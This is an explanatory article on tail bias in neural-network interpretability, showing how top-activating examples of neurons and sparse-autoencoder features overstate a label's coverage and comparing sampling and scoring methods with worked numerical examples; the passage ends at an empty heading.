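# Tail bias in top-activating examples: what they miss about a neuron or feature

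## How top-k examples are chosen and how little of a unit's activity they show

Top-activating examples are the inputs on which one part of a neural network responds most strongly. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, often read a handful of these inputs and infer what that part represents from what they have in common. But these inputs can differ from the ones on which the part usually responds. Tail bias is the error of inferring its usual behaviour from the extreme upper end of its range.

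The simplest such part is a neuron, which adds up weighted inputs from the layer before it, applies a simple function and outputs a single number, called its activation. A neuron outputs one activation per token (a word or piece of a word) in a language model and one per image in a vision model. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" for anything in a network that outputs one number per input. The other common kind of unit is a feature of a sparse autoencoder.

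Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated kinds of input. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, describe one that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, small network that learns to rewrite the first network's internal activity as a sum of a few active features drawn from a large set. If x is the list of neuron activations in one layer on one token, the SAE approximates it as

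x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

where b is a constant, each d is a fixed pattern across the neurons, and fᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i on that token. In the terms of Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, fᵢ measures how much the SAE uses the feature and dᵢ specifies what the feature represents. The SAE computes fᵢ from a weighted sum of x and replaces any negative result with zero. In Bricken and colleagues' design, training also penalises large total activation. Most features therefore sit at exactly zero on most tokens. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, worked with SAEs of up to 131,000 features and more, and report that fewer than 60 were nonzero at a time. When a feature's activation is above zero, researchers say that it fires.

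### From a corpus to a label

The top-k procedure is short:

1. Run a large body of text, the corpus, through the model.
2. Record the unit's activation on every token.
3. Sort by activation.
4. Keep the first k entries, each with some of the text around it.
5. Look for a theme that the k passages share, and write it down as a short phrase. This phrase is the explanation, or label.

Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe how the AI company OpenAI explained neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. OpenAI's researchers ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through the model, nearly four million tokens in total. For each neuron, they gave the five excerpts with the highest single-token activations to GPT-4, a much larger model, which wrote the explanation. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in a set of course notes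 titled *Automated Interpretability*, instead report that the top 20 of 50,000 inputs were used. In both accounts, each explanation is based on at most 20 inputs out of tens of thousands.

Practice has changed little since. In October 2026, Zhang and Wang still described the standard pipeline as showing a language model a small set of high-activation examples. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts descriptions of SAE features, appears to work the same way. *Circuit Insights* (2025) traces the site's descriptions to OpenAI's method but notes that nobody has documented the exact procedure in detail.

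Top-k selection is popular partly because it saves labour and memory. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 MLP neurons, and Lee and colleagues point out that describing that many by hand would take an enormous amount of labour. A program that needs only the top k examples can keep a running list of k entries per unit and discard everything else. This memory advantage is smaller than it looks because many pipelines save all the nonzero activations anyway. *Automated Interpretability*, the documentation for EleutherAI's Delphi library, recommends caching activations over at least 10 million tokens before a separate sampler picks the examples. Once the cache exists, picking examples differently takes very little extra computation.

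The other reason is that the top examples usually look coherent, which makes the unit easy to label. Atkinson and Feucht report that OpenAI got better explanations from highly activating examples than from random ones. The random examples seem to have been drawn from all text, and a rarely firing neuron doesn't fire on most of that. If so, the result tells us little about how top examples compare with random examples on which the unit does fire. OpenAI was fairly careful about what its explanations covered. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, and describes that score as accounting for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior".

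### An invented unit

The following feature is made up, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. It fires on 10,000 tokens of a corpus and its maximum activation is 10. The 20 strongest activations all fall on text about chess, so a researcher who reads them labels the feature "chess". Four bands of equal width, from zero to the maximum, hold the following:

| Activation | Number of activations | Mean activation | Share that the label fits |
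|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2.5 | 8,000 | 1 | 10% |
| 2.5 to 5 | 1,500 | 3 | 50% |
| 5 to 7.5 | 480 | 6 | 90% |
| 7.5 to 10 | 20 | 9 | 100% |

The top 20 examples are 0.2% of the activations. Although each is strong, together they contribute only about 1.2% of the summed activation. The sum is 8,000 × 1 + 1,500 × 3 + 480 × 6 + 20 × 9 = 15,560, and the top 20 contribute 180 of it.

The share of a unit's activations that a top-k list shows depends on how often the unit fires. Bricken and colleagues report that their features typically fire on between one token in a million and one in a thousand. Over the 100 million tokens behind their feature displays, that is between 100 and 100,000 activations per feature. A top-20 list would therefore show 20% of the activations for the rarest of these features and 0.02% for the most frequent. Neurons in the same model fire much more often than features, so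 the list would show an even smaller share of their activations.

A top-k list can show every activation of a feature that rarely activates. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) used corpora of only 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens. Requiring ten activating examples per feature excluded 51% of the features of an SAE trained on the language model Apertus-8B. If a feature has fewer than ten activations in the corpus, a top-10 list includes all of them, and any bias must come from the corpus being small.

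### Three other ways to pick examples

Random sampling gives every nonzero activation the same chance of selection. Quantile sampling ranks the activations by size, divides them into groups with the same number in each, such as deciles, and draws equally from each group. Interval sampling divides the range from zero to the maximum activation into bands of equal width and draws equally from each band, however many activations it holds. Bricken and colleagues used eleven such bands when they judged their features by hand.

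Suppose the researcher wants 40 examples of the chess feature. Paulo and colleagues gave their explainer model the same number when they compared top, random and decile sampling. The table shows the average make-up of the 40, rounded to whole examples.

| Activation | Top 40 | Interval sampling | Decile sampling | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2.5 | 0 | 10 | 32 | 32 |
| 2.5 to 5 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
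| 5 to 7.5 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 7.5 to 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns match because decile sampling covers the range of ranks evenly, and most ranks have low activations. Each decile holds 1,000 activations, and the lowest eight deciles all lie below 2.5, so taking four examples from each gives 32 from that band. The ninth decile lies entirely between 2.5 and 5. Only the tenth reaches higher, and it mixes 500 activations from the 2.5 to 5 band with the 480 and the 20 above. Its four examples include one of the top 20 about 8% of the time, and a random sample of 40 does so about equally often. Decile sampling does vary less, because it always takes 32 examples from the lowest band, while a random sample could easily take 28 or 36.

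Interval sampling draws equally from each band, which gives activations very unequal chances of being shown. Ten draws take half of the activations in the top band but only one in 800 in the bottom band, so a given activation in the top band is 400 times as likely to appear as one in the bottom band. The method is also sensitive to outliers, because the maximum activation sets the edges of the bands. Zhang and Wang raise this objection to equal-width bins in scoring explanations, and it also applies to choosing examples. If the chess feature had one stray activation of 40, the bands would run from 0 to 10, 10 to 20, 20 to 30 and 30 to 40. All of the original 10,000 activations would fall in the lowest band, only the stray would fall in the highest, and the two between would be empty. Quantile groups would hardly change. Zhang and Wang therefore split activations by quantile, into low, medium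 and high thirds.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines selection rules, using up to ten top examples plus five from each quartile of the nonzero activations. For the chess feature, this would give an average of about 16, 3, 1 and 10 examples from the lowest band to the highest. The explainer would get both the common weak cases and the rare strong ones, but few in between.

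A method's name can mislead readers about which examples it shows. *Circuit Insights* describes MaxAct*, which saves a feature's 1,000 strongest activations and draws 15 of them at random. For the chess feature, the strongest 1,000 are the top decile, so the 15 would come almost entirely from the two middle bands, and about three times in four they would include none of the top 20. For a feature that fires only 1,000 times, the same procedure would sample at random from all its activations. This is a good argument for the rule proposed by van der Ben and colleagues that papers report both the number of activating examples and how they were selected.

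### Coverage and sensitivity

A label can be wrong about a unit in two ways. Its coverage, which is the share of the unit's activations that the label fits, can be low. Its sensitivity, which is the share of inputs matching the label on which the unit fires, can also be low.

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the difference between sensitivity and coverage with a small example. A neuron sees six images, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and fires on the first three. The correct label is "pet". The label "dog" has perfect sensitivity, since the neuron fires on every dog, but its coverage is 67%, because it leaves out the cat. "Animal" has perfect coverage and a sensitivity of 50%. Someone who looked only at the three images that activate the neuron could not choose between "pet" and "animal". Top-k examples have this limitation too, and so do the three alternatives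 above, as long as the researcher looks only at inputs on which the unit fires. To find the sensitivity of the chess label, the researcher would need to know how much chess there is in the corpus. If 4,000 tokens matched the label and the feature fired on 2,000 of them, sensitivity would be 50%, but the researcher could not calculate this from the list of activations alone.

Readers who go to the original papers should be careful with the vocabulary, which conflicts:

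- Bricken and colleagues treat the feature as a detector of some context. They call coverage "specificity", and they use "sensitivity" in the sense defined above.
- Paulo and colleagues treat the explanation as a detector of the feature's firing. Their "sensitivity" is therefore coverage. Their "specificity" is a third quantity, the share of non-activating examples that the explanation correctly rules out.
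- Oikarinen and colleagues call coverage "recall" and sensitivity "precision".

When two papers report high specificity for different labels, they may have measured unrelated things.

Even with the definition fixed, the chess label's coverage depends on which activations are counted and how they are weighted. Coverage is 100% on the top 20 examples. If every activation counts once, the label fits 800 + 750 + 432 + 20 = 2,002 of the 10,000, or 20%. Averaging the four bands equally gives (10 + 50 + 90 + 100) / 4 = 62.5%. Activations can also be weighted by strength. If those that fit the label are as strong on average as the others in their band, they sum to 800 × 1 + 750 × 3 + 432 × 6 + 20 × 9 = 5,822 out of 15,560, or about 37%.

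The sampling rule determines which of these figures the examples reflect. About 25 of the 40 examples picked by interval sampling would concern chess (62.5%), compared with about 8 of the 40 picked by decile or random sampling (20%). An explainer model given the first set has good reason to answer "chess", but with the second set it has good reason to answer something else or to find no pattern at all.

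Coverage by count also depends on the threshold for counting a unit as active. Oikarinen and colleagues note that evaluations based on highly activating inputs count only a top percentile as active. If the chess feature counted as active only above 5, coverage by count would be 90%; above 2.5, it would be 60%. The band average also depends on an arbitrary choice, the number of bands. With two bands instead of four, it falls from 62.5% to 53%.

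Counting every activation equally seems best for someone who wants to know what it means that the feature has just fired, and by that standard the chess label is wrong four times in five. But most of the activations it misses are around 1 on a scale that runs to 10. If they barely change the model's output, a label that ignores them may still describe nearly everything the feature does.

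## What units respond to at lower activation levels

A top-k list can have an obvious theme even when the unit has no meaning. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through BERT, a language model that can turn a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They treated each number as the activation of one neuron and read the top ten sentences from each corpus separately.

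Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in each corpus, but the meaning changed from one corpus to the next. Its top-activating sentences from Quora questions asked about the meaning of a song. Those from Wikipedia opened with a date and described historical events. Those from a sample of novels described a character taking something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

Two annotators then looked for patterns in lists of ten sentences. They knew which corpus each list came from, but not whether its sentences were top examples or chosen at random. Some of the top lists were for neurons and others were for random directions, which are weighted sums of the 768 numbers with random weights.

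| Ten sentences | Lists | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The top sentences for a random direction looked as coherent as a neuron's, even though nothing in BERT's training gives a random direction a meaning. In the last row, at least one annotator saw a pattern in about half of the random lists, so a researcher working alone will sometimes find a theme by chance.

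Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT represents sentences. It gives sentences with similar meanings similar representations, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction tend to be close together and share a topic. Each corpus also occupies its own region, so a different corpus yields a different group of sentences. Annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora.

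This fault, dependence on the corpus, is separate from ignoring weak activations. Someone who read every activation of neuron 221 on Quora, down to the weakest, would still have seen only questions. But pooling the corpora can turn the first fault into the second. When the researchers compared a neuron's top ten sentences in one corpus with its top ten in another, the two ranges of activation overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, all ten sentences from one corpus activated the neuron more strongly than all ten from the other, so a top-ten list for the pooled text would show one theme and leave the other at lower activations.

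### SAEs with random parts

SAE training is meant to find better directions than random ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with versions that had one part held at or near random values. For each of 200 features per SAE, a language model wrote an explanation, and a second model used it to guess which of 100 passages made the feature fire. Blind guessing would be 0.5 accurate. Ordinary SAEs scored 0.90, and the closest partly random version scored 0.87.

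The explanations came from up to 15 top examples per feature, but they were tested on 100 passages, half of which activated the feature at varying strengths and half of which did not activate it. The near tie is therefore not a result of testing only on top activations. However, the single accuracy figure pools all the strengths, so it doesn't show how either kind of SAE does at low activations.

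The SAEs that came so close were only partly random. Each feature's direction could move up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point, and the weights that determine when a feature fires were fully trained. When Korznikov and colleagues froze those weights at random values instead, the SAEs did much worse, with only about 30% of features scoring above 0.7. That version is the closest equivalent to BERT's random directions. The researchers call their result a critique of how the field evaluates SAEs rather than a verdict against SAEs, which seems right. A good explanation score is weak evidence that the model uses a feature's direction, but most features that fire at random don't get a good score.

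Bricken and colleagues had tried a different control in 2023, training an SAE on a language model whose weights they had shuffled. Many of the SAE's features fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file", so their top-k lists would look coherent. The researchers could make little sense of the other features.

### Scoring the whole range

Bricken and colleagues thought their earlier work had relied too heavily on top examples. They write that many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning in their top examples but show their other meanings at lower activation levels. For the 2023 study, they therefore drew examples from all eleven equal-width activation bands. One author, who did not know whether a unit was a feature or a neuron, formed an overall interpretation of each unit and scored bands separately using that interpretation.

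The median score was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 means that the annotator could not form a hypothesis. Among the features, examples from higher activation bands fit the interpretation better than those from lower bands.

The study scored only 412 bands across 162 features and neurons, or about two and a half of the eleven bands per unit. The scoring is also more lenient towards weak bands than it looks, because only five of the 14 points measure how well the tokens in a band fit the interpretation. The other nine are for the annotator's confidence, how specific the interpretation is, and whether the unit promotes the next tokens one would expect. A band in which no tokens fitted could therefore score 9, and the researchers regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable. But a score of 12, which the typical feature band received, requires at least three of the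 five points for fit.

For a few features, the same researchers could use a program instead of an annotator. One feature responds to Arabic script, which a program can recognise from the characters. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the corpus but 81% of the tokens on which this feature fires. That share rises to 98% for activations above 5 and falls to 25% when the feature is barely active. Someone who read only the strong examples would label the feature correctly but overestimate how much of its activity the label covers. Even 25% is about 190 times Arabic's share of the corpus, so a weak activation is still evidence of Arabic, although it usually falls on something else.

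*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) has a similar case, a feature for apostrophes. The paper's text describes the feature as active only on apostrophes, but the caption to a chart of its activations gives the more careful claim that apostrophes are the majority, particularly at higher activations.

Percentages like these can be wrong if the program that classifies the text makes mistakes. Bricken and colleagues also studied a feature for DNA sequences, using a program that accepted only strings of the letters A, T, C and G. At lower activations the feature often fired on text that the program rejected. When the researchers read a random selection of examples, they found that in all but two of the disagreements the feature was indicating a DNA sequence that the program had missed. In one case, the program failed because of a space between two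 triplets, as in "TGG AGT". In another, the feature fired on the conventional prefix to a sequence, and ablating the feature there made the model worse at predicting the letters that followed.

The Arabic figures may have a milder form of this problem. That program counts punctuation and other characters shared between scripts as non-Arabic, so some of the missing 19% could be Arabic text too.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

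Most features have no such simple test. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, and found features for subjects as specific as the Golden Gate Bridge. They asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well each feature's description matched the text on which it fired:

- 3: the description cleanly identifies the text.
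- 2: it is loosely related to the text, or related to something nearby.
- 1: it is only vaguely related, or related to a more distant part of the passage.
- 0: it is irrelevant to the whole passage.

Claude 3 Opus rated how well roughly 1,000 activations for each of four features matched the feature's description. The researchers had picked these features because their meanings seemed straightforward. Strong activations of all four were rated highly consistent with the descriptions, and the ratings fell as activations weakened. The bridge feature's strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge, while its weaker ones included other tourist attractions, similar bridges and other monuments.

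*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, objects to naming the feature after the bridge. According to the post, Anthropic's own ratings show that the description is irrelevant to the median activation, and the label fits fewer than 10% of activations. The 10% figure was estimated by eye from the published graph, so it could be well off. It also depends on whether a rating of 2, for example for a passage about another bridge, counts as a fit.

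The post also criticises Anthropic's feature browser for showing examples from evenly spaced bands without stating how many activations each band holds. Readers who see equal numbers of examples from each band can easily assume that the bands are equally common. In the invented chess feature, the lowest band holds 8,000 activations and the highest 20. The post suggests printing each band's share of the activations beside its examples, which would take almost no effort and would let readers estimate coverage.

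One commenter replied that activations should count in proportion to their size, which raises coverage for the chess feature from 20% to 37%. Templeton and colleagues likewise expect very weak activations to mean little, and they hold that the largest ones affect the model's behaviour most. The second claim is about the model's output, so it could be true even if the 10% estimate is accurate.

Whether the name is a problem depends on how the feature is used. The post's example is an alarm that shuts down an AI system when a "code error" feature fires too much. If most of the feature's activations had nothing to do with code errors, the alarm would often go off falsely, and raising the threshold would make it miss some real errors. The objection is correct for uses like this, where every activation counts equally. But someone who sets the bridge feature to ten times its maximum to make the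 model talk about the bridge, as Anthropic did, needs only the strongest activations to be about the bridge.

### Five explanations for weak activations

Templeton and colleagues offer five explanations for the loss of fit at low activations and do not choose between them. The explanations make different predictions, and the last column of this table lists those for the bridge feature.

| Explanation | What a weak activation would mean | What would support it |
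|---|---|---|
| Graded confidence | The model has some evidence that the text is about the bridge | The activation climbs as the text gives more clues, and is zero on text plainly about something else |
| Related concepts | The text is about something similar | The activation is low but above zero on text plainly about another landmark |
| Interference | An unrelated feature is strongly active, and its direction overlaps with this one | Strengthening the unrelated feature artificially makes this one rise |
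| Imperfect SAE | The SAE has not cleanly separated this feature from others | The misfires vanish in a better SAE trained on the same model |
| Slightly wrong label | The feature responds to something a little different from the bridge | A rewritten label fits new examples, both strong and weak |

There is evidence on some of these possibilities. The DNA feature may start firing only after the first few tokens of a sequence, as one would expect if activation tracked the model's confidence. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026), a study of the open model Llama 3.1, supports the idea that weaker activation can reflect related concepts. The researchers took a feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" and wrote sentences at four levels of relevance, from quantum physics to cappuccino. Both the average and the maximum activation rose at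 each level. A sentence about someone choosing a macchiato over hot chocolate leaves little doubt about its subject, so low confidence probably doesn't explain its lower activation. But there were only four sentences per level, and because the researchers started from the label, the test cannot show what else makes the feature fire weakly.

The ratings of the bridge feature don't fit the related-concepts explanation well. A passage about another San Francisco landmark should get at least a 1. If the median activation has a rating of 0, then at least half of the activations are on text that Claude 3 Opus considered unrelated. However, it may have missed some connections. Anthropic's feature for transit infrastructure fires strongly on trains, tunnels and bridges, and weakly on instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. A rater given the label "transit infrastructure"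 could reasonably call those instructions irrelevant, but they would look related under a label such as "ways through or across something". In that case, the low rating would be the result of too narrow a label.

Features can interfere with each other even when their meanings are unrelated, because a model that represents more features than it has neurons cannot keep all their directions at right angles. Suppose the SAE measures a feature by how far the model's activity extends along that feature's direction. If another feature is active at a strength of 10 and the cosine of the angle between the two directions is 0.1, it adds 10 × 0.1 = 1 to the measurement, which would be a typical weak activation for the chess feature.

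An imperfect SAE can have a similar effect. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a learned feature may lie at a slight angle to the ideal one, and that this could appear as inconsistent behaviour in the lower activation bands. Strong examples would hardly reveal the error, because a small tilt barely reduces a large activation. They also trained a second language model on the same data from a different random start, and an SAE on that model also contained an Arabic feature. The activations of the two features had a correlation of 0.91, but the second was more specific to Arabic at activations between 0 and 1. At least some of the first feature's weak activations on other text are therefore an avoidable part of representing Arabic. Since both the language model and the SAE had changed, the comparison can't separate interference within the model from a fault in the SAE. Comparing two SAEs trained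 on the same model would separate them better.

More than one explanation can apply to the same unit, and each calls for a different response. A researcher can correct a wrong label without changing the network. Fixing misfires from a poorly trained SAE requires a better SAE, but that would not remove interference within the model.

### Coffee, coffins and climate change

The clearest example of a wrong label gives Ronge and colleagues' paper its title. A feature in layer 29 of Llama 3.1 is labeled "references to coffee", but it fires on the token "coff", which occurs in both "coffeeshop" and "coffins". It does not fire on an ordinary passage about coffee, where "coffee" is a single token. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with "casket" instead of "coffin". The label "the token 'coff'" would fit both what activates the feature and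 its effect on the model's output.

The researchers tested chosen sentences and did not sample the feature's range, so they did not measure weak activations. They also selected their examples, which therefore can't be used to estimate how common such labels are. The case does show that a better label can resolve a mismatch between a label and a unit, so the mismatch need not be noise.

Two other findings in the same paper are closer to tail bias. In one, a feature labeled as being about climate change and its impacts fires on 96.67% of tokens. Only a small share of ordinary text is about climate change, so the label must fit only a tiny share of the tokens that activate the feature, however well it describes the examples it was based on.

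Other features reach their maximum only on the marker that opens every text. One, labelled "monetary values and financial information", has an activation of 156 there. Ronge and colleagues report that activations on this marker can be orders of magnitude higher than on ordinary tokens. In interval sampling, such a maximum would push nearly all ordinary text into the lowest band, like the stray activation in the chess example.

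## How the choice of examples changes an explanation and its score

Researchers usually label units with two language models. The explainer reads examples on which a unit fires and writes an explanation. The scorer reads only the explanation and predicts where the unit fires in other text, and better predictions give a higher score. The choice of examples matters at both steps because the explainer can only describe patterns in the examples it is given, and a mistake in the explanation can lower the score only if the test includes examples that expose it.

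Paulo and colleagues introduced two tests. In detection, the scorer reads a passage and predicts whether it activates the unit. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the scorer predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the unit. Guessing scores about 0.5 on either test.

Fuzzing and detection scores can differ sharply for the same explanation. One feature, which often fires on the word "is", had an explanation about verbs that link a subject to additional information. The explanation scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scorer could see that a marked "is" fitted the description. It scored only 0.43 on detection, because many passages contain such a verb and the explanation doesn't specify which of them activate the feature.

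### Top, random and decile samples compared

Paulo and colleagues used these tests to compare ways of choosing examples for more than 500 features from an SAE trained on Google's open model Gemma 2 9B. They gave the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 passages of 32 tokens each, which were either the strongest activating passages, a random selection, or a selection spread across the deciles of activation. They then gave the scorer 200 other passages per feature, with ten from each decile and 100 that did not activate the feature.

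They also ran a test that takes less compute, called embedding, in which a small model measures how similar each passage is to the explanation. The explanation gets a high score if activating passages score as more similar to it than the rest. The table gives median scores and, in brackets, the range for the middle half of the features.

| Test | Top examples | Random examples | Examples from each decile | No examples (a random explanation) |
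|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.73 (0.64–0.83) | 0.76 (0.68–0.86) | 0.77 (0.69–0.87) | 0.51 (0.45–0.57) |
| Detection | 0.72 (0.62–0.82) | 0.74 (0.62–0.84) | 0.74 (0.64–0.85) | 0.51 (0.45–0.58) |
| Embedding | 0.70 (0.58–0.80) | 0.66 (0.56–0.78) | 0.68 (0.57–0.80) | 0.51 (0.44–0.57) |

The researchers write that broader sampling significantly improved the scores. It did for fuzzing, but detection scores rose by only 0.02, and the top examples scored higher on embedding. The embedding result probably deserves less weight, because when people rated how well 81 explanations fitted the text, their ratings correlated at only 0.32 with embedding scores, compared with 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection.

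Scores vary much more between features than between sampling methods. The middle half of the features spans about 0.2 on each test, five times the largest gap between methods. But with 500 features, each median should have a standard error of only a little under 0.01, so the 0.04 gap on fuzzing is probably real, while the 0.02 gap on detection could be partly due to chance. For comparison, showing the explainer 40 examples instead of 10 raised both fuzzing and detection scores by 0.03.

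Random and decile sampling score almost the same because, as with the chess feature, they give the explainer almost the same mix of examples. The experiment therefore in effect compares the strongest activations with typical ones. It doesn't test interval sampling, which uses bands of equal width, although Bricken and colleagues used that method and Paulo and colleagues present their approach as following theirs.

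The test passages also came equally from every decile, so weak activations count as much as strong ones, which gives explanations based on typical examples an advantage. A test that weighted activations by strength might have favoured explanations based on the top examples.

### Buffy and the leftovers

For one feature in the same study, the top examples led the explainer to describe the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Examples from the whole distribution led it to add "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television character. The broader explanation scored 0.93 on detection, against 0.74 for the narrow one. If the narrow explanation correctly ruled out all 100 non-activating passages, a score of 0.74 means that it recognised only 48 of the 100 activating ones.

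The other feature fires on descriptions of food, often leftovers. Given the top examples, the explainer identified this pattern, and its explanation scored 0.89 on detection. It produced a vague explanation from random examples, about tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, which scored 0.54.

The scores show that most of the food feature's weak activations were also about food. To reach 0.89, the food explanation must have recognised at least 78 of the 100 activating passages, which were drawn equally from all ten deciles. The theme was present in the typical examples, but too faint for the explainer to notice. The buffer feature's top examples, in contrast, didn't contain part of what the feature responds to.

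Scores for single features are noisy, so cases like these need some caution. Van der Ben and colleagues redrew the activating examples several times and measured how much of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features. For detection, the share was only 18% on one model and 7% on another. But they used much smaller corpora, and the differences between the explanations here are easy to see.

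Across all 500 features, explanations based on top examples are more concise and specific. They are better for ruling out text that does not activate the feature, but worse for identifying text that does, especially in the lower deciles. Explanations based on broader samples also do worse in the lower deciles, but the drop is smaller.

### How a score can hide the bias

Paulo and colleagues point out that testing only on the strongest activations would have hidden this drop. The standard test, called simulation, came close to doing that. OpenAI introduced it in 2023 along with its explanations of GPT-2 neurons. The scorer predicts how strongly the unit fires on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Simulation costs at least five times as much as detection or fuzzing, so researchers usually run it on few passages. They usually use a "top-and-random"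 sample, which combines some of the passages with the strongest activations and some chosen at random from the whole corpus.

A rarely firing unit is inactive on nearly all random text. The test therefore mostly measures whether an explanation can distinguish very large activations from zero, and it barely covers weak activations.

The invented chess feature shows how much this can inflate a label's score. Suppose the corpus has 10 million tokens, 4,000 of them about chess, and the feature fires on half of those 4,000. Suppose also that the label is scored on the 20 tokens with the strongest activations and 20 random tokens. The top 20 are all about chess and have activations between 7.5 and 10, while the random tokens are almost certainly not about chess and have an activation of zero. The correlation between "is about chess" and the activation is then at least 0.98.

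Over the whole corpus, it is much lower. Because both quantities are zero on nearly every token, the correlation is close to

(sum of activations on chess tokens) / √(sum of squared activations × number of chess tokens)

If every activation equals the mean of its band, this is 5,822 / √(40,400 × 4,000), or about 0.46. The two calculations use the same label and feature and differ only in their test tokens.

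Bricken and colleagues dealt with this by importance weighting. They drew test examples from the whole range of activations, then gave less weight to examples from over-represented groups so that the weighted set resembled the corpus. This corrects the sample, but the feature's activations in the corpus are nearly all zero, so an explanation can now score well largely by predicting zero. The label "chess" misses about 8,000 of the feature's activations and wrongly predicts about 2,000 more, for a total of 10,000 errors. A label that predicted zero everywhere would also make 10,000 errors, and both would be right on 99.9% of tokens.

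Correlation separates these two labels, since a constant prediction has no correlation with the activations. Detection avoids the problem by using equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, so a scorer who always answers "no" gets 0.5.

Tests with the same name can measure different things. The detection test used by van der Ben and colleagues compares top-activating passages with random ones, so, like top-and-random simulation, it doesn't check whether an explanation covers weaker activations. An explanation that covers only the strongest activations could score well on their version and poorly on the original.

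### Asking people about the whole range

In studies of vision models, human raters have usually seen a neuron's top images and judged whether the label fits. This measures only how well the label covers the strongest activations. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the labelled concept across all images. A label then scores lower if it misses images that activate the neuron weakly, or if it fits many images that don't activate the neuron.

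Having people check labels against a large dataset is expensive, at about $600 for one label and 50,000 images. A small random sample doesn't work, because most concepts are rare. In the chess corpus, about five in six random samples of 180 tokens would contain no activations.

The researchers therefore choose images unevenly and correct for it afterwards. SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, estimates which images contain the concept. Images are more likely to be shown when the activation and SigLIP's estimate, each measured from its average, have a larger product. One draw in five is uniform, so any image could be picked. An image that was ten times as likely as normal to be picked then counts a tenth as much, which removes the bias from the uneven choice in expectation.

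This cut the number of images needed by a factor of about 13. Raters in this study made mistakes about 23% of the time. Combining their answers with Bayes' rule, which takes the error rate into account, cut the number of ratings needed by a further factor of three. Together, the two changes cut costs about fortyfold, so a study of 1,000 pairs of neurons and explanations cost $2,160 instead of about $90,000.

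The best explanations reached a correlation of only about 0.2. Two methods that use language models to describe highly activating images did no better than simpler ones, which Oikarinen and colleagues partly attribute to overly specific explanations. The best-scoring method, linear explanations, was the only one designed to fit the entire range of activations, but its lead may be overstated because its labels came from SigLIP, which also helped to score them. The results also come from neurons in image classifiers. SAE features tend to have fewer unrelated meanings than such neurons, so top examples may describe them better.

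### Text that ought to activate a feature

Detection and fuzzing also favor coverage, which EleutherAI, the research group behind the Delphi library, calls recall. EleutherAI has acknowledged that they test precision only weakly, because random text is easy to rule out. Precision here means the share of text matching the label on which the feature fires. If a feature's true meaning is "chess openings", the label "board games" will still correctly reject a random passage about tax law. A harder test would use passages that activate a similar feature but not this one.

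In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measure a feature's sensitivity, or how reliably it activates on matching text, without using a description of the feature. They give a language model 15 short passages that activate the feature, ask it to write ten similar ones, and count how many of the new passages activate the feature. In early trials, also giving the model an automatically written description made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the descriptions were too general.

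The paper applied this to an SAE with a million features. Of 1,347 features whose explanations scored at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Six percent is fewer than the paper's word "many" suggests, but it does show that a high explanation score doesn't guarantee that a feature fires wherever its theme appears.

To check whether the model had written bad passages, human raters compared 62 passages that failed to activate a feature with real examples. They judged 79% of these indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the feature, so the failures seem to be due mostly to the features and not the passages. But the researchers could test only about a fifth of the features they sampled, because they left out those that fired too rarely or stopped firing when the passage was shortened, and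 the 6% figure may not hold for the rest.

This method also has tail bias. Ten of the 15 passages are top examples, and the other five are sampled with probability proportional to their activation. For the chess feature, about 12 of the 15 would be about chess, so the new passages would also be about chess. The result would show how reliably the feature fires on chess, but almost nothing about its other activations.

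### Choosing examples for the explainer

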